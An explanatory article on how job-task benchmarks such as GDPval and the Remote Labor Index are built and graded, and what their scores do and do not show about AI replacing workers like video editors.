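# Testing AI on real job tasks, such as video editing, to judge when it can replace human workers

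## Jobs, tasks and what it means for AI to replace a worker

A job-task benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, taken from or modelled on paid work, that researchers use to score AI systems. One task might be to cut a commercial from raw footage. The researchers compare the AI's version with a professional's, and people use the scores to argue more broadly about when AI will be able to replace the workers who do these tasks.

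Suppose a company sends an editor four hours of filmed customer interviews, with written instructions for a sixty-second commercial. The editor watches all of it, picks out perhaps a dozen usable sentences, arranges them to make a case for the product, covers the cuts with other images, and adds music and titles. If an AI system received the same footage and instructions, and the company liked its version just as well, that would show that the system could do this assignment, from these instructions, on this occasion. It would be much less clear what the result meant for the editor's employment, partly because everyday words such as "job" and "task" overlap in meaning.

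A *task* is a piece of work with a definite output, such as the commercial. The *brief* is the client's written instructions, and the *deliverable* is the file or files the editor hands over at the end. In a benchmark, judges compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's, which is called the *reference deliverable*.

A *job* is larger than a task. The International Labour Organization defines it as the "tasks and duties performed, or meant to be performed, by one person", a definition reproduced by Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency. The words "meant to be" matter because people hold jobs partly for what they would do if something went wrong. In the full sense, a job is all the tasks, responsibilities and relationships that one worker is paid for. For example, if a commercial makes a customer appear to praise something she criticised, the editor has to answer for it, and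 their next commission may depend on how they handle it.

An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) require an agent to work in an interactive environment, such as a browser or a desktop, and to follow a loop of observing and acting. The *harness* is the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. For the commercial, the model might send a command to transcribe the interviews, and the harness would run the transcription software and return the text. The model would then send a command to cut out six seconds of one interview, look at some frames of the result, and adjust the cut. The same model will edit far worse if its harness gives it no way to check the picture or the sound, so a benchmark score measures the model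 and harness together.

### What the official list of an editor's tasks contains

To know how much of a job a test covers, researchers need a list of the job's tasks. American researchers mostly take theirs from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. According to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*, the database has data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements. The department gathers the information through ongoing surveys of workers in each occupation, sometimes with help from occupation experts.

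O\*NET OnLine's *Film and Video Editors* (code 27-4032) lists 22 tasks. My Next Move's *Data sources for Film & Video Editors* shows that the task statements came from people in the job in 2020, so the list is older than the present generation of AI video tools. The tasks can be roughly sorted by whether an outsider could grade the result, though the entry does not do this.

| Kind of task | Examples from the entry | What a grader could examine |
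|---|---|---|
| Making picture, sound or graphics | Trimming segments to length; combining the best shots of a scene; piecing sounds together into a soundtrack | The file itself |
| Preparing and checking | Reviewing footage sequence by sequence; studying scripts; verifying time codes | Mostly the faults that show up later in the file |
| Working with other people | Conferring with producers and directors; supervising other workers; holding screenings | Nothing in the file; someone would have to observe the exchange |

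On this reading, ten of the 22 tasks produce something that could go into a deliverable, five are preparation and checking, five consist mainly of dealing with other people, and two are hard to place. In one of those two, the editor shapes plot, score, sound and graphics into a whole while working closely with several other departments, so the task involves both producing a file and negotiating with people. Another reader might put a few tasks in different rows.

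The count also doesn't show how editors divide their hours among the tasks. In the survey behind the entry, 92% of editors reported face-to-face discussions every day, 58% reported constant contact with others, and 68% called working in a group or team extremely important. The sixty-second commercial requires most of the work in the first row of the table and much of the work in the second. It requires very little of the work in the third, because the editor receives the company's wishes in writing.

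The occupation is small, with about 43,500 employees in the United States in 2024 and median pay of $70,980 a year. Official projections put its growth at 3% to 4% between 2024 and 2034.

### Four claims that people run together

"AI is coming for video editors" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that AI could help with or do some of a job's tasks. Economists call the estimated share of such work *exposure*. In the best-known version, from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a task is exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half at the same quality. The same quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. If such software halves the time an editor needs to find the best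 lines in four hours of interviews, finding them is an exposed task. The editor may still do everything else, and may spend the saved hours on a second commercial. Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure does not distinguish AI that assists workers from AI that displaces them. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, also state that exposure is not a measure of displacement or actual adoption, or a forecast of wages.

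A stronger claim is that AI can do a task on its own. The agent takes the brief and the footage and returns a deliverable that is good enough. A job-task benchmark tests this claim directly.

The claim that AI can do the whole job is much stronger. For an editor, that would mean doing all 22 tasks on the official list, plus any the list omits, well enough for an employer to rely on the work week after week.

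The last claim is about people's behaviour. *Substitution* occurs when an employer or client uses AI for work that they would otherwise have paid a person to do. This can happen before AI can do the whole job. For example, a small firm that would have hired an editor for one commercial may settle for a plainer AI version at a fraction of the price. The editor then loses the commission, even though the AI could not do the editor's whole job. If a firm would never have hired anyone to make its videos, making them with AI is not substitution, however many it makes.

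In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) distinguish four nested layers: what AI can do, what available tools make usable, what workers use, and what workers delegate by building AI into a regular workflow. To measure delegation, they compared about 888,000 instruction files that people had written for their agents and published on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with O\*NET's task statements. Delegation followed technical capability more closely than it followed chatbot use. However, it was lower in the best-paid and most highly educated occupations, which capability alone could not explain. The files come mostly from technically skilled early adopters, so they are a better guide to where delegation is starting than to how common it is. Delegating a task also falls short of replacing the worker, since an editor who sets up an agent to sort footage every morning still has a job.

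The number of exposed tasks also doesn't determine what happens to employment and pay. In their lecture *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that the effect depends on which tasks are automated, and complain that economists "habitually equate" exposure with job loss. If automation removes the expert part of a job, more people can do what remains, so employment tends to rise while wages stagnate or fall. If it removes the inexpert part, the remaining work is more specialised, so employment tends to fall while wages rise. Taxi drivers are their example of the first case and proofreaders of the second. By 2018 the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States was 249% above its 1980 level, but their wages had grown less than other workers'. The number of proofreaders had fallen 60%, and the wages of those who remained had grown considerably more. Two occupations are not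 enough to prove the theory, but they show that knowing AI will affect a job isn't enough to predict whether employment or wages will rise or fall.

### From rating jobs to testing AI on the work

The first widely known estimates came from people reading job descriptions. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand, "eyeballing" the O\*NET tasks of each. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could perform all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 otherwise. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict these labels from nine O\*NET variables, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to give 702 occupations a probability of computerisation. The classifier reproduced the hand labels well in their tests, which shows that the labels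 were consistent with the nine variables but not that they were correct.

Occupations that scored above 0.7 counted as high risk, and they accounted for 47% of US employment. Film and video editors, who were not among the 70, scored 0.31, just above the line between low and medium risk.

Readers soon mistook the 47% figure, a claim about what machines could do, for a forecast of job losses. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, described it in *Oops* (2022) as an estimate that 47% of US jobs "would likely be eliminated by technology over the next 20 years", and pointed out that this had not happened. But Frey and Osborne had written, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They partly invited the misreading, though, by suggesting that their probability scale could serve as a rough timeline and that the high-risk jobs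 might be automatable in "perhaps a decade or two".

They later revisited the question for generative AI. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, they now expected remote jobs to be more open to automation and creative jobs less so, though creative workers might face more competition and lower pay. Video editing is creative work that people can often do remotely, so it is not obvious whether this prediction makes it more or less open to automation.

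Eloundou and colleagues moved the rating down from whole occupations to single tasks. Human annotators, and separately the model GPT-4, put each task into one of three main classes. E0 meant no exposure; E1 meant that a language model alone could halve the time; E2 meant that it could do so only with further software built around it. From these they computed three scores for each occupation:

- α = E1
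- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

where E1 and E2 stand for the shares of the occupation's tasks in each class. Imagine an occupation with 20 equally weighted tasks, of which four are E1 and eight are E2. Its α is 0.2, its β is 0.4 and its ζ is 0.6, so the same judgements about the same tasks make the job look lightly or heavily exposed.

The amount of credit given for additional software changes the economy-wide figures just as much. On the middle measure, β, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. That 19% drops to 3% with no credit for additional software and rises to 49% with full credit. Mouchel and colleagues, who rebuilt the measure with newer models, conclude that no data can settle how much credit to give, because the question is how far unbuilt software should count as exposure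 today.

The raters were another source of doubt. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their annotators knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations. Using AI raters instead did not solve the problem. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication by Yin and colleagues that applied the 2023 rubric with three newer models and found a 3.6-fold divergence in average exposure.

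A more direct method than asking raters is to give AI the work. OpenAI's GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built from the work of experienced professionals, does this for tasks in 44 occupations, and the Remote Labor Index does it for remote projects from professional settings. Lund and colleagues value the Remote Labor Index because it tracks what AI systems demonstrably do, whereas exposure scores record what annotators think they could do. Such tests are better evidence of whether AI can do a particular task. But readers who want to know whether AI can do whole jobs, or when it will, still have to infer that from the scores.

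### The steps from a score to a date

The usual argument is roughly that AI will replace video editors by a certain year because judges found its work at least as good as a professional's on a certain share of a set of editing assignments, and that share has been rising at a certain rate. This argument depends on six premises.

1. *The tasks represent the job.* The assignments in the benchmark resemble, in kind and in proportion, the work that clients and employers pay editors to do.
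2. *The grading tracks what a client would accept.* When a judge rates the AI's commercial as good as the reference deliverable, a client who had paid for it would have been satisfied too.
3. *The score's trend continues.* Future systems go on improving on these assignments at something like the past rate, up to the level that the argument needs.
4. *The milestone is well defined.* A milestone is a stated condition whose first fulfilment counts as the date on which a job became automatable or automated. "AI can replace editors" has to name such a condition, or there is nothing for the date to be the date of.
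5. *Nothing essential lies outside the tasks.* An agent that can do every assignment separately can also do whatever connects them, including the parts of the job that leave no file behind.
6. *Employers act on the capability.* Once AI can do the job, employers and clients use it in place of people, and do so soon enough for the date to hold.

An argument about when AI will be *able* to do the job needs only the first five premises. The sixth is needed to claim that editors will actually lose the work. Because the premises must all hold, the argument is less certain than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the first five together about 33% (0.8⁵) and all six about 26% (0.8⁶). The conclusion could be more likely than these figures, since AI could also displace editors in a way that no benchmark measures, for instance if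 clients stopped wanting edited commercials.

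## How real work is turned into test tasks

Whether a benchmark's tasks represent a job depends on how researchers choose them. OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both meant to test AI on real paid work. GDPval started from official statistics on occupations, while the Remote Labor Index started from a website where clients hire freelancers. Both then left out a great deal, which affects what can be concluded about a job from a score.

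### GDPval: from the economy down to the task

GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP), which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used to choose which sectors to cover. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, including manufacturing, government, finance and information. Within each sector, they picked the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its work was digital. To measure that share, they had an AI model, GPT-4o, label each of the occupation's O\*NET tasks as digital or not, and gave more weight to the tasks that O\*NET rates as relevant, important and frequent.

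Retail supplied only four occupations, so the final list has 44. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the full list, which includes film and video editors.

Choosing by sector brought in some small occupations. Concierges earn $1.8 billion a year in total, compared with $477 billion for general and operations managers. Each occupation has 30 tasks, so a simple average over the tasks gives the two equal weight. The 60% rule also admits jobs that involve a lot of physical work. Registered nurses qualified, but GDPval contains only computer work, so it tests documents such as care plans and not bedside work.

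Professionals then wrote the tasks. They needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and had 14 on average. Fewer than one applicant in ten got through the interview, background check, training and quiz. Each professional wrote a request, usually with reference files, and supplied a deliverable that fulfilled it. Some deliverables were existing work, and others were made the same way for the benchmark.

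AI models screened the draft tasks for faults, such as work that seemed to need only five minutes. At least three people, and on average five, then reviewed each task. One reviewer from the same occupation had to confirm that a colleague could complete it with the materials supplied. The result was 1,320 tasks, half of which take a professional four hours or less. OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the main results come from these.

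Experts rated the tasks 4.4 out of 5 on average for representativeness, meaning how typical each task is of its occupation. A set of typical tasks can still miss most of a job. The 220 public tasks involve 26 of O\*NET's 41 broad work activities, but only 208 of 1,470 specific tasks, or 14%. In the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Patwardhan and colleagues narrowed the abstract's description from economically valuable tasks to economically valuable "knowledge-work tasks".

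### The Remote Labor Index: from a marketplace up

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues wanted projects that clients had paid for. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, or Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. They chose the categories of Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, over O\*NET, because O\*NET describes the continuing duties of long-term workers and many of its activities are very general, such as "Read materials to determine needed actions".

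Forty-three of Upwork's 64 categories of work met the researchers' conditions (an appendix to the paper gives 45). The researchers advertised in each of these categories and recruited 358 freelancers, who had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs. They collected 550 pieces of past work from these freelancers, at an average price of $41. After cleaning and further checks, the benchmark had 240 projects in 23 categories, including video and animation. The advertisements brought in 207 of these projects, and the researchers commissioned the rest or found them elsewhere to include less common kinds of work. They published ten projects and kept the other 230 private so that developers could not train models on them.

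The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large. The average time was similar for 275 jobs by 60 randomly chosen Upwork freelancers, so the projects are about as long as ordinary freelance work. They are less typical in other ways, because the freelancers chose which past work to offer and could sell only work they had the rights to, which probably kept out many projects for secretive clients.

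The researchers also kept a project only if the freelancer's deliverable was good enough for a reasonable client to accept. Freelancers sometimes misunderstand the request or hand in poor work, but the test set excludes those failures. The AI is therefore compared only with successful human work, which makes it look somewhat worse than it would beside the freelancers a client might actually hire.

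In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham judge the Remote Labor Index somewhat more realistic than GDPval, because clients commissioned its projects while experts devised GDPval's. They also note that both benchmarks supply all the relevant information and nothing else. This is less artificial for freelance work, because a client who hires a freelancer has already separated the project from the rest of the business. The Remote Labor Index is therefore a better guide to the work of a freelance editor than to that of a staff editor at a television station, who has to know the house style, the archive and the producers.

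### What the filters take out

Discarding work that is harder for AI than the work that remains makes the score overstate how close AI is to doing the job, while discarding easier work makes the score understate it. Neither team measured these effects, so the directions given below are judgements.

| Work left out | Benchmark | Examples | Likely error in the score as a measure of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
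| Physical work | Both | Photography, nursing care | Too high, though only slightly for editors |
| Work that needs contact with clients or colleagues | Both | Tutoring, project management | Too high for most jobs |
| Open-ended roles | Remote Labor Index | Long-term contracts | Too high |
| Work that depends on unwritten knowledge or a firm's own software | GDPval | Following a house style that nobody has written down | Too high |
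| Work whose result takes time to show | Remote Labor Index | Getting a website to rank higher in searches | Unclear |
| Work with private information | Both | Most legal categories on Upwork | Unclear |
| Formats that the grading website cannot display | Remote Labor Index | Desktop and mobile apps | Too low for remote work as a whole, because AI is good at coding |
| Writing that AI can often do already | Remote Labor Index | Articles, advertising copy | Too low for remote work as a whole; no effect for editors |
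| Very short tasks | GDPval | Anything that looks like five minutes' work | Too low, because models did best on the shortest tasks |

The effect of a filter can vary greatly from job to job. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of the projects, so including them would have provided little information. This is sensible for a test meant to measure progress, but it means the score understates how much of the whole freelance market AI can do. The omission makes no difference for video editing, where most of the filters that do have an effect make the score too high.

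For editors, the largest omission is contact with other people. Neither benchmark tests conferring, supervising or holding screenings, which are all on the O\*NET task list for editors. In some other jobs, it is less certain which way leaving out such contact skews the results, because chatbots already handle part of the contact with customers.

The rule against delayed results is harder to assess. Graders of the Remote Labor Index must be able to judge a deliverable on the spot. They can compare an AI's commercial with the human editor's for pacing, sound and finish, but a company pays for a commercial to sell something, and it may take weeks to find out whether it worked. The editor's version might sell more because the editor understood the audience, or the AI's might sell just as well despite looking less polished.

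Graders view the work on a website, and Brand and Burnham trace the benchmark's lean towards multimedia to the requirement that people can judge the output by looking or listening. The website plays finished videos in the common formats, but its list of supported formats includes no project files from video-editing programs. Clients sometimes want the project file as well as the film, so that another editor can change the cut later. An AI that produced a good film without an editable project file would lose no marks on this benchmark, even if the client needed that file for revisions.

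### A brief with the questions already answered

Both teams required complete instructions. For the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer who had done the job supplied the brief and the files, and the researchers requested anything missing until someone could finish the project without outside information. They kept close to the client's original wording where they could.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) describes one of the projects, a commercial for a firm called Skyline Tree Services. The brief asks for about sixty seconds of flat, two-dimensional animation, set to a voiceover the client provides, that takes viewers through the firm's process and builds trust in it. Before anyone could write that brief, someone had to decide that the firm needed an animated commercial and choose its length, look and exact wording.

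Clients often start with much less, perhaps "we need something for the website". The editor then has to ask who will watch the video, what the firm wants viewers to do afterwards, and which other companies' videos the client likes. Sometimes clients learn what they want only when they see a first draft they dislike. OpenAI acknowledges the problem, giving the example of a lawyer who might have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help. Both benchmarks begin after this work is done, so their scores overstate how well an agent would do if it had to start from the client's first message.

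Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the instructions in GDPval's requests help. They cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the short versions, and struggled especially to work out the missing context. They report no matching test of professionals, who might also have done worse with fewer instructions. The model also had no client to question, so the experiment did not test whether it would have asked good questions.

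The lack of a client can also put the AI at a disadvantage. Agents on the Remote Labor Index are told "Do not ask any questions", so they must guess wherever the brief is still ambiguous. The freelancer could have messaged the client, and so could an AI system in ordinary use. But the researchers worked hard to make the briefs complete, so agents probably gain more from the added detail than they lose by being unable to ask questions.

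### How agent benchmarks compare with the labour market

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are unusual in how much ordinary work they include. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues examined 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, to see how well they matched the work Americans do. They built two classifications from O\*NET. One sorts work by field, into 23 job families subdivided into occupations and tasks. The other sorts it by activity, such as getting information or coordinating other people's work. They then used GPT-5 to assign each of 10,288 sampled benchmark tasks to every field and activity it involved. In a check on 90 tasks, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

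Programming and mathematics dominate the benchmarks, although computer and mathematical occupations account for only 7.6% of US employment. Several other highly digital fields hardly appear in them.

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

The imbalance is just as strong among activities. Benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues estimate that these activities make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, weighting each activity by its importance in each job. Benchmarks pay very little attention to interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to researchers' preference for work that they can specify in writing and check easily. That fits what the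 two teams discarded, since conversations are hard to put in a file and to grade.

GDPval covered 48% of the fields and 59% of the activities, more than almost any other benchmark. The Remote Labor Index covered 22% and 17%, but Wang and colleagues could examine only nine of its public projects, so these figures are weak evidence about all 240. A single task is enough to count a field as covered, so the measure shows which kinds of work are missing altogether, but a benchmark may include very little of a field it covers.

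### Choosing the duties that workers want to hand over

In *JobBench*, a benchmark from May 2026, Li, Feng and colleagues object to choosing tasks by their economic value, as they say GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do. They argue that testing which valuable deliverables an agent can produce alone treats the agent as a substitute for the worker and encourages developers to build one. They want workers' preferences to count in choosing tasks, so that higher scores would mean progress on work people would be glad to give up.

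The benchmark draws on Workbank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated each duty of their own occupation from 1 to 5 by how much they would like AI to take it over. The researchers took occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked them by total wages to factor in economic value, and chose 35. Within these, they kept duties that also rated above 3 and that they could turn into gradable computer tasks. Professionals sketched the tasks, and AI tools helped expand the sketches into sets of files, instructions and grading criteria. The benchmark has 130 tasks, half in a main set and half in an easier one.

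To make sure the grading criteria were achievable, Li and colleagues dropped any task on which their trial agents, taking all attempts together, failed to satisfy more than 90% of them. But just as the Remote Labor Index removed writing that agents could already do, this filter removes work that no current agent can do, which makes AI look more capable.

The argument about workers' wishes is about what developers should build, and it gives no reason to think GDPval measures ability badly. Workers also don't usually decide whether to automate their jobs, so an employer may automate a duty they enjoy and leave them the one they hate. The duties people most want to lose may also be the tedious ones, which would make them a poor sample of the job. Li and colleagues themselves warn strictly against using JobBench to decide whether AI can replace workers.

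Li and colleagues' comparison of individual tasks is more useful for that question. Reporters in the survey particularly wanted help checking facts against reference material. In the GDPval journalism task chosen for comparison, the agent receives a ready-made packet of sources and edits one article from it. The JobBench journalism task gives the agent several years of water-quality data, official guidance and health surveillance records. The agent has to reconcile them, find where contamination exceeded the legal thresholds and identify the communities at risk before it can prepare anything for publication.

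GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% on GDPval and 38.9% on JobBench's main set. The scores aren't directly comparable, because GDPval counts how often judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, while JobBench awards points for meeting predefined criteria. JobBench's easier set covers the same occupations, but its tasks have fewer conflicting sources and require no web searches, and scores on it were 26 to 31 points higher. This suggests that much of the main set's difficulty comes from how the researchers built the tasks around the duties, not from the workers' preferences.

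### One model, two pictures

The contrast between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is larger still. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval, while the Center for AI Safety reports that it scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Depending on which score they saw, someone might think that AI was ready to take over most office work or that it could do almost no paid work at all.

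The tasks account for much of the difference. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, which usually end in a document or spreadsheet and typically take a few hours. The Remote Labor Index includes many projects in animation, 3D modeling, architectural drawing and music, and its typical project takes more than a day. Language models have had far more success with text than with video. But the two teams also used different graders and harnesses, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much of the difference comes from the tasks.

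Results within GDPval come closer to doing that, because the same kind of grading applies throughout. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional in 81% of comparisons on counter and rental clerks' tasks, but in only 17% on film and video editors' tasks. These figures are rough because there are only five public tasks per occupation, but the gap is probably too wide to be chance. If the percentages held for larger samples, the model would score about 75% on a benchmark with nine clerks' tasks for every editing task, and about 23% if those proportions were reversed.

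## How finished work is graded and what the scores are

Some of the gap between GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval and its 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index comes from how the work is graded. GDPval's graders compare unlabelled deliverables and pick the better one. The Remote Labor Index's graders decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as the finished job. Many other benchmarks grade with checklists. A commercial could do well under one method and fail under another, so the percentages can't be compared directly.

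### Blind comparison with a professional

In GDPval, an expert from the relevant occupation receives the request and reference files, and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, each of which took more than an hour on average. The *win-or-tie rate* is the share of comparisons in which the experts rated the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

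The experts could sometimes guess which deliverable came from an AI, because the researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. An expert with strong feelings about AI could have marked the work up or down.

Experts also disagreed with each other, with two of them giving the same verdict 71% of the time. Such disagreement pulls scores towards the middle. If the professional's version were always better but graders picked the wrong one in a fifth of comparisons, the AI would score 20% instead of 0%. With the same error rate, a model whose work was always better would score 80% instead of 100%.

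Work that loses a comparison in GDPval can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues took comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts to rate how bad its work was. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning the employer could have used the work but the professional's was stronger. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, a category that covers things like a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In another 23%, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. The win-or-tie rate counts a slightly weaker memo and a dangerous diagnosis as one loss each, though an employer would care about the difference.

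The ranking also combines different qualities of the work. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy, such as correct calculations. Claude had the higher overall score. Some experts may have given more weight to presentation than an employer relying on the calculations would.

### Would a reasonable client accept it?

Graders for the Remote Labor Index read the brief, open the input files, and compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's. They know which one is the reference. Mazeika and colleagues tell them to judge as a "reasonable client" would, and to set their own tastes aside. They choose one of three verdicts:

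1. The AI's work does not satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's, or is of much lower quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. The AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The same as 2, and the AI's work is better overall.

Three people grade each deliverable and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that receive a 2 or a 3.

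A deliverable can fall between the first two verdicts if it is a little worse than the freelancer's but still something the client would pay for. A grader who takes "as well as" strictly will fail it, so the automation rate may leave out some usable work. The time limit could instead make the rate too high, because a client who went on using the files might find faults that a grader missed. Graders had up to 20 minutes and took 11.4 on average, for projects that took the freelancer a median of 11.5 hours.

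Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. Agreement was bound to be high because almost everything failed in that first round of testing. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree on about 95% of them, so the figure is little evidence of whether graders would agree on good work. The researchers also audited every deliverable that graders had marked as a success, which is a better safeguard, but it can't catch work that was wrongly failed. They expect agreement to fall as AI deliverables become more complex.

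### Checklists

Mazeika and colleagues considered grading each project against a detailed checklist, but decided against it after finding in early trials that a deliverable could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. For example, an animation for the tree-care commercial could last about sixty seconds, use the supplied voiceover, and cover each step of the firm's process, yet look so clumsy that the firm would be embarrassed to show it.

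Across roughly 400 evaluations in 2025, graders found that 35.7% of AI deliverables were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. A checklist could catch most of these faults. The most common complaint was poor quality, which affected 45.6% of deliverables and is much harder to break into checklist items before anyone has seen the work.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, took the opposite view when they built Agents' Last Exam. Its tasks come from projects that professionals had already completed, and a program scores each result against a hidden reference or a list of criteria. In most tasks, the work must first meet a condition to score anything. For instance, instructions for a cutting machine get zero if the tool would collide with something. Otherwise, the program measures how closely the finished surface matches the design. A video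 clip may have no exact answer, so an AI model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about it and the program adds up the answers.

This is cheaper than paying experts, and researchers can repeat it whenever a new model comes out. It also limits which tasks they can use. Sun and colleagues list "Design an RPG game with monsters" as unsuitable because there is nothing to check the result against. They prefer a task in which the agent reproduces an existing game. But clients often pay designers and editors to make choices that nobody has specified, so a benchmark built this way will miss much of what makes creative work hard.

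A checklist can produce two very different scores from the same work. The *full pass rate* counts only tasks on which the agent earned full credit, while a partial-credit score averages the marks. If each task has 20 requirements and the agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, its partial-credit score will average 95%, but it will fully pass only 36% of tasks (0.95²⁰). *DAYJOB* (2026), which gives agents a short request and a large workspace of files, also requires them to meet every item on the list. Clients apply neither rule consistently. They would probably ask for a quick fix if one caption had a typo, but reject the film if it named the wrong company.

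### Why equality is near 50%

In a blind comparison, even a second professional just as good as the first would not win or tie 100% of the time. So a win-or-tie rate of 48% does not mean that AI can do 48% of the work, though readers often take it that way.

Suppose two equally good professionals do the same set of tasks, and judges call a share *t* of the comparisons ties. The remaining 1 − *t* are split evenly, so each professional wins (1 − *t*)/2. Adding the ties gives each a win-or-tie rate of

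(1 − *t*)/2 + *t* = (1 + *t*)/2.

Parity, where the model and the human win equally often, is 50% if there are no ties. When ties are added to the model's wins, parity rises to 55% if a tenth of comparisons are ties and 65% if three tenths are. On wins alone, parity is (1 − *t*)/2, where *t* is the share of ties, so any ties put it below 50%. Epoch AI, which republishes GDPval results, notes that the public leaderboard has both measures. Comparing one model's wins with another's wins plus ties is misleading.

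GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, so it lost 15.1% of comparisons. It won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more of the comparisons were ties. Graders therefore very probably preferred its work to the professionals' overall, for tasks of this kind with instructions this complete.

It is harder to say what score on the Remote Labor Index would mean parity with human workers. If a second freelancer did each project and was graded against the first, some of the new work would be unacceptable, because the researchers screened only the first freelancer's work. Graders would also sometimes prefer the original to acceptable new work. If 85% of the second freelancer's deliverables were acceptable, and half of the comparisons between acceptable versions were ties with the rest split evenly, the second freelancer would score about 64% (0.85 × 0.75).

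Those two inputs are invented, and the leaderboard has no entry for a second freelancer, whose true score could easily be 50% or 80%. The highest score on the leaderboard, Fable 5's 15.8%, is far below any of these figures, so AI was well behind freelancers in July 2026 even without that comparison. The gap in the data will matter much more once agents score 40% or 50%, because nobody will know whether they have caught up. The researchers could fill it fairly cheaply by paying new freelancers to do a sample of the projects.

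### Counting projects and counting money

The automation rate gives a $50 logo and a $5,000 animation equal weight. Mazeika and colleagues also report two measures in money. *Dollars earned* is the total that freelancers charged for the projects the AI completed. *Autoflation* is the percentage by which the cost of all the projects falls if each goes to the cheapest producer of acceptable work, whether that is the freelancer or one of the tested agents:

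autoflation = 1 − Σ min(*H*, *A*) / Σ *H*

Here *H* is the freelancer's price for a project and *A* is the cost of the cheapest agent that completed it. If no agent completed it, *A* is infinite and the freelancer's price is used. Suppose there are three projects and one agent, which completes only the second.

| Project | Freelancer's price | AI's cost | Cheapest acceptable work |
|---|---|---|---|
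| First | $100 | Failed | $100 |
| Second | $200 | $20 | $20 |
| Third | $700 | Failed | $700 |
| Total | $1,000 | | $820 |

The automation rate is 33%, dollars earned are $200, and autoflation is 18%. If the AI had instead completed the third project for $20, the automation rate would still be 33%, but dollars earned would be $700 and autoflation would be 68%.

Completion rates and earnings also diverged in the actual results. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average. GPT-5 completed four projects and earned $1,180, while Grok 4 completed five and earned $858.

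Autoflation makes AI look cheaper than it would be for a real client, who doesn't know in advance which projects the AI will complete. In the example, a client who tried the AI on all three projects would pay $60 for the attempts, then pay the freelancers $800 to do the two that the AI failed. The client would save 14% and would still have to spend time checking the work.

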